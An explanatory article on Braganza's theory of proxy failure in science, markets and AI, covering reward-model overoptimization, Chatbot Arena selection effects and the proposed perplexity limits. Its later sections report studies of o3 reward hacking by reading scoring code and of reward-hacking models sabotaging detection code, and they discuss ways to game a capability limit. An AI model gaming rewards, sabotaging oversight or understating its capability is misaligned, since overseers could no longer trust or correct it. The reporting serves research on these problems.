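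There may be some selection among societies. Countries lose people and investment to one another, and voters can replace governments that let markets do too much harm. But these checks are slower than bankruptcy, and competition between countries may favour economic or military power instead of welfare. In Braganza's simulation, the only check on the whole system is that individuals care about its goal.

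A defender of markets could reply that profit is a much better proxy than a publication count. Prices combine what millions of people know about their own needs and costs, which no government office could collect. A free purchase is also some evidence that the product is worth its price to the buyer. Pollution is a familiar exception, because much of the harm falls on people who took no part in the sale.

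In his work on nudges, Braganza challenges the idea that purchases show what people want. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that makes people more likely to pick a certain option, without forbidding the others or making them much more expensive. Governments nudge people to save for retirement, for example by enrolling them in a pension plan unless they opt out. Shops and advertisers use similar methods to sell things.

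In his 2022 working paper *Market paternalism*, Braganza criticized what he calls the consumerist claim, that more consumption generally means more welfare. If sellers can raise consumption by nudging people, then a rise in consumption doesn't show that people got more of what they wanted. He finds it odd that many who defend the claim attack government nudges as manipulative but play down market nudges.

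Braganza again explains market nudges by cultural evolution. Suppose a supermarket sells more sweets when it puts them next to the till. It earns more, and other supermarkets copy it, perhaps without knowing why it works. A display that led people to buy less would disappear. Over many years and products, the surviving nudges all push towards more consumption, although nobody planned this and few shoppers would have asked for it. Braganza calls the result an "invisible paternalist", after Adam Smith's invisible hand. He argues that it has far more coordinating power than any government.

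After surveying the literature, he concludes that there is clear evidence that market nudges cause or worsen obesity, mass surveillance and the climate crisis. Marketing plausibly contributes to these problems, but each has many other causes, and the important question is how much of the harm would remain without the nudges. Braganza continued this line of work in two articles in 2025. *Nudging society to consume* is about the combined effect of consumption nudges on society, and *Reappraising consumption nudging*, written with Jakob Kapeller, is about nudges and liberty in a time of climate change.

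The argument depends on nudges working, but when Maier and colleagues corrected a large review of nudging studies for publication bias, they found no evidence of an effect on average. Some nudges, such as automatic enrolment, may still work very well while others do nothing. Sellers are well placed to find the ones that work, because they can try many, check their sales and keep only the successful ones.

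## Proxy failure as a general theory, and what it says about AI

Braganza's work on science and markets is about people who compete. John, Braganza and colleagues argue that the same process also occurs in brains, animals and computer programs, where there may be nobody trying to win. They call it proxy failure, by analogy with "market failure", and count even a partial divergence between proxy and goal as a failure.

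### How the theory works

The theory involves a regulator, a goal, agents and a proxy. A regulator is anything that appears to pursue a goal by giving feedback to others, and the agents are whatever receives the feedback. The proxy is the output or property of each agent that determines the feedback it gets. Neither the regulator nor the agents need to be conscious. Peahens, for example, choose mates partly by their tails, which favours healthy offspring if healthy males grow better tails. The peahens are the regulator, the peacocks are the agents and the tail is the proxy. The peacocks don't plan to deceive anyone. Males with more attractive tails leave more offspring, whatever made the tails attractive.

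John and colleagues classify many other systems in the same way.

| System | Goal | Proxy | Agents | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsupial births | Healthy offspring | Speed in finding a teat | Newborns | Mother |
| Addiction | Learning what is valuable | Bursts of dopamine | Plans and habits in the brain | The organism |
| Web search | Relevant results | The search algorithm's ranking | Websites | Search company |
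| Social media | Entertainment, for example | Clicks, time on the platform | Videos and other content | Social media company |
| AI | Success by ethical means | Objective function | Possible strategies | The AI system's architecture |

Addiction is their most original example. The brain has to divide time and attention among activities, and the chemical dopamine helps it estimate their value. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain overvalues taking the drug. Over time it also becomes less sensitive to dopamine, so the person needs larger doses and everything else seems less worthwhile. The habits that compete for the brain's resources are only patterns of connections between neurons, so they can't cheat.

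The theory makes three main claims. Systems with a goal typically use a proxy to pursue it. Feedback based on the proxy then creates pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal. They actually diverge only if nothing in the system counteracts this pressure.

The pressure arises only when feedback has consequences for the agents, and it grows with the stakes. The system must also be complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that do little for the goal. These are often easier than ways that serve both, so agents shift towards them, sometimes neglecting useful work that the proxy doesn't measure. John and colleagues expect that in more complex systems, the best way to raise the proxy is less likely to be the best way to serve the goal, but they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this.

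Several things can counteract the pressure. Some biological signals are very hard to fake because the quality they indicate directly causes them. In other systems, the regulator raises its standards as fast as agents learn to meet them. School grades, for example, can rise for everyone and still show who is ahead. The strongest constraint is selection acting on the regulator, as when a peahen that chooses a poor mate has fewer surviving offspring. John and colleagues expect proxy failure to be most persistent where regulators are not under such selection, as in some public institutions.

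### Three objections

The journal published the article with commentaries by other researchers. One objection was that some of the ecological examples are not failures. If peahens that prefer long tails still get healthier mates than peahens that choose at random, tail length remains a useful sign of health, however extravagant tails have become. The theory allows for this, because it predicts only a pressure toward failure, and a proxy can stay informative while it inflates. But this also makes the theory hard to refute, since any failure can be attributed to the pressure and any success to a constraint that held it back. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure the pressure and the constraints separately, before they know the outcome.

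Another objection was that people often use heuristics, or rules of thumb, without this kind of trouble. Someone who takes an umbrella when the sky is dark is relying on a good proxy for rain. This example does not count against the theory, because clouds do not change in response to people's forecasts. Picking the fullest restaurant is also a sensible rule for a tourist, but if enough tourists follow it, restaurants have a reason to fill their window tables with friends. A heuristic that works well is therefore a counterexample only if the things being judged respond to the judgement.

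Commentators also argued that divergence is a normal feature of adaptive control. A system that adjusts to a changing world will always have signals that are somewhat out of date, and it uses the resulting errors to correct them. On this view, divergence is part of a working process and shouldn't be called "failure". John and colleagues' third claim, that proxies diverge only when correction is too weak, is compatible with this. The disagreement is about whether correction is usually strong enough. That seems a reasonable assumption for an organism shaped by natural selection, but much less so for a university ranking.

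### Braganza's remarks on AI

Braganza compares the proxy to an AI system's objective function. He also equates competitive pressure in society with optimisation pressure in machine learning, meaning how strongly training optimises for the objective function.

He also sees social counterparts to three problems that Dario Amodei and colleagues described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The first is reward hacking, where an AI system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. The second is side effects, as when a cleaning robot breaks a vase because breaking vases doesn't lower its reward. Pollution is a similar side effect in a market. The third is scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when checking everything it does would take too much time or money. Journal editors have this problem when they can't repeat the experiments in the papers they receive.

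Braganza also warns that AI could make existing proxy failures worse, because it can optimise harder than people and has no moral restraint. A sales manager paid by monthly revenue may still refuse to mislead an elderly customer. If a company replaces the manager with a program built to raise the same number, it loses that restraint unless someone builds it into the program.

He and his co-authors describe AI as an ideal small-scale setting for studying Goodhart's law, but leave a full analysis of it to others.

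### What happens when training pushes harder

Developers often train language models with a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The predicted preference is the proxy. If it differs from what the designers want, the problem is called reward misspecification.

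Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people rate every answer would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, optimised a language model against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one.

The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the true score followed the formula

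true score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to its starting value at d = 5. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself by rewarding high-scoring answers, gave a similar curve with log d in place of the last d. Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, could withstand more optimisation.

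Braganza's simulation also did best at moderate pressure, but mainly because its agents could get discouraged, which a language model can't. The decline that Gao and colleagues found comes from optimisation exploiting errors in the proxy. This is closer to Goodhart's law, so their experiment supports the general idea of proxy failure better than it supports Braganza's particular model.

Jacek Karwowski and colleagues come closer to Braganza's mathematics in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They also use the angle between the proxy and the true reward, but in a space that has many dimensions and covers everything a system could do in a small artificial environment. They found that, unlike in Braganza's simulation, optimising the proxy can do harm even at angles below 90°, because a system's options are limited.

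Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is 45°. At first, each unit step in the proxy's direction raises the true reward by about 0.7. When the system reaches the edge of what is possible, it has to turn, say by 60°. Each unit step along the edge still raises the proxy by 0.5, but it may now point 105° away from the true reward and lower it by about 0.26. In about a fifth of the experiments, the true reward fell in this way as optimisation continued.

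They also derived a rule for stopping in time. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most 45°, training can safely continue until the path has turned by more than 45° (90° − 45°). The rule is cautious and may give up some improvement. It also requires an upper limit on the angle, which designers rarely know. Similarly, nobody has measured Braganza's goal angle for a real profession.

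### Reward hacking in recent models

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the research organisation METR described many cases of reward hacking by OpenAI's model o3. When asked to make a program run faster, o3 instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed. On a set of AI research tasks, o3 hacked the scoring in about 30% of attempts, compared with under 1% on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the difference was partly because o3 could see the full scoring code in many of the research tasks. This fits the theory, since a visible proxy is easier to target.

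When METR asked o3 afterwards whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times. This only loosely resembles lock-in, because a system can describe a goal without having a motive to pursue it.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what reward hacking does to a model in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about possible hacks and trained it on real coding tasks where those hacks could work. Once the model learned to hack, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. The effect was much weaker when they told the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting, although it still hacked.

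Faulty rewards are still a practical problem for developers. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Braganza's simulation removes losing agents, but training a single AI model repeatedly adjusts one set of numbers and removes no one. John and colleagues address this by treating possible strategies as the agents. Strategies that earn more reward become more likely and others become rarer, which resembles selection. But unlike Braganza's simulated agents, strategies have no talent, get no satisfaction and can't decide that effort is pointless, so most of his results about effort have no equivalent in AI training.

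It is even harder to find an AI counterpart to the intrinsic incentive. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which can limit reward hacking, but this penalty favours the old behaviour whether or not it served the goal. Training a model to be honest and to respect its users' intentions is a closer match. If it works, it gives the model a reason to turn down a hack that would raise its reward, much as professional pride might for a scientist.

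The intrinsic incentive in Braganza's simulation is fixed, but MacDiarmid and colleagues' results suggest that pursuing a bad proxy can change a model's wider behaviour, including the behaviour that was supposed to restrain it. So there is no good reason to expect the simulation's stable compromise to appear in AI training.

### Competition between developers

The companies that build AI fit proxyeconomics more closely. They compete for customers, investors and staff, they copy successful methods from one another, and many of their employees care about how the technology affects the world. Applying the theory to them goes beyond what Braganza has written.

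One proxy AI companies have competed on is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

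Choosing the version with the highest score can raise a model's score even if the model gets no better. If 27 equally good versions receive scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above the versions' true level. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the gain is genuine, and new votes after release can correct part of the error.

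Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of data from the Arena. Training on a large share of it raised a model's win rate on a test resembling the Arena from 23.5% to 49.9%, but slightly lowered its score on a general knowledge test. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study and said every developer was free to test several versions.

In Braganza's terms, this looks like corruption without cheating, since developers were following the site's rules. How much harm it did is less clear, because visitors' preferences are part of what makes a model useful, and a company with a low rank could still find customers. Only a few developers lead the field, and they change their methods deliberately, so their situation is closer to the version of Braganza's simulation in which agents choose their practices than to the one in which practices spread mainly by survival.

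### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge collection of documents. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

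Here the goal is to keep AI from advancing faster than humans can oversee it. The incentive is also reversed, because a company that wants to continue development has a reason to make its model look less capable than it is.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example. A company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might find it hard to tell subtler ones apart from legitimate research, such as training a model to predict several pieces of text at once.

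Even honest figures can mislead, because models divide text differently into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same 100 words equally well, with a total error of 140 units. If one splits the words into 140 tokens and the other into 200, their errors per token are 1.0 and 0.7. The second model looks much closer to the limit although it is no better. A shared test that measured error per word or per character would fix this.

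Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One, 凤凰网科技 reports, is that a company could easily make the figure worse without weakening the model.

Another drawback of loss is that it doesn't reflect what models learn after pretraining, when reinforcement learning teaches them to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, scoring 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

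Kaplan's remaining objection is that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce behaviour that people don't want. Proxyeconomics would predict this shift, because effort moves to whatever the measure leaves out. The shift could weaken the limit and might also make the resulting models more dangerous.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress perplexity does not capture. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved over time, at 52% of the speed of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this also held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a limit gave companies a reason to put everything into the later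 stages of training.

Kaplan proposes also tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This resembles Braganza's advice to combine several measures. Each added measure can become a target too, but a company would find it harder to make all the measures look low at once, especially if it also needed to show customers how capable its models were.

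Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity. They expect people would notice the worst abuses and developers could then improve the standard. On Braganza's account, such improvements would probably be slow if the leading developers controlled them. Larsen and colleagues want a reasonable third party to judge whether companies comply, and note that Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one.
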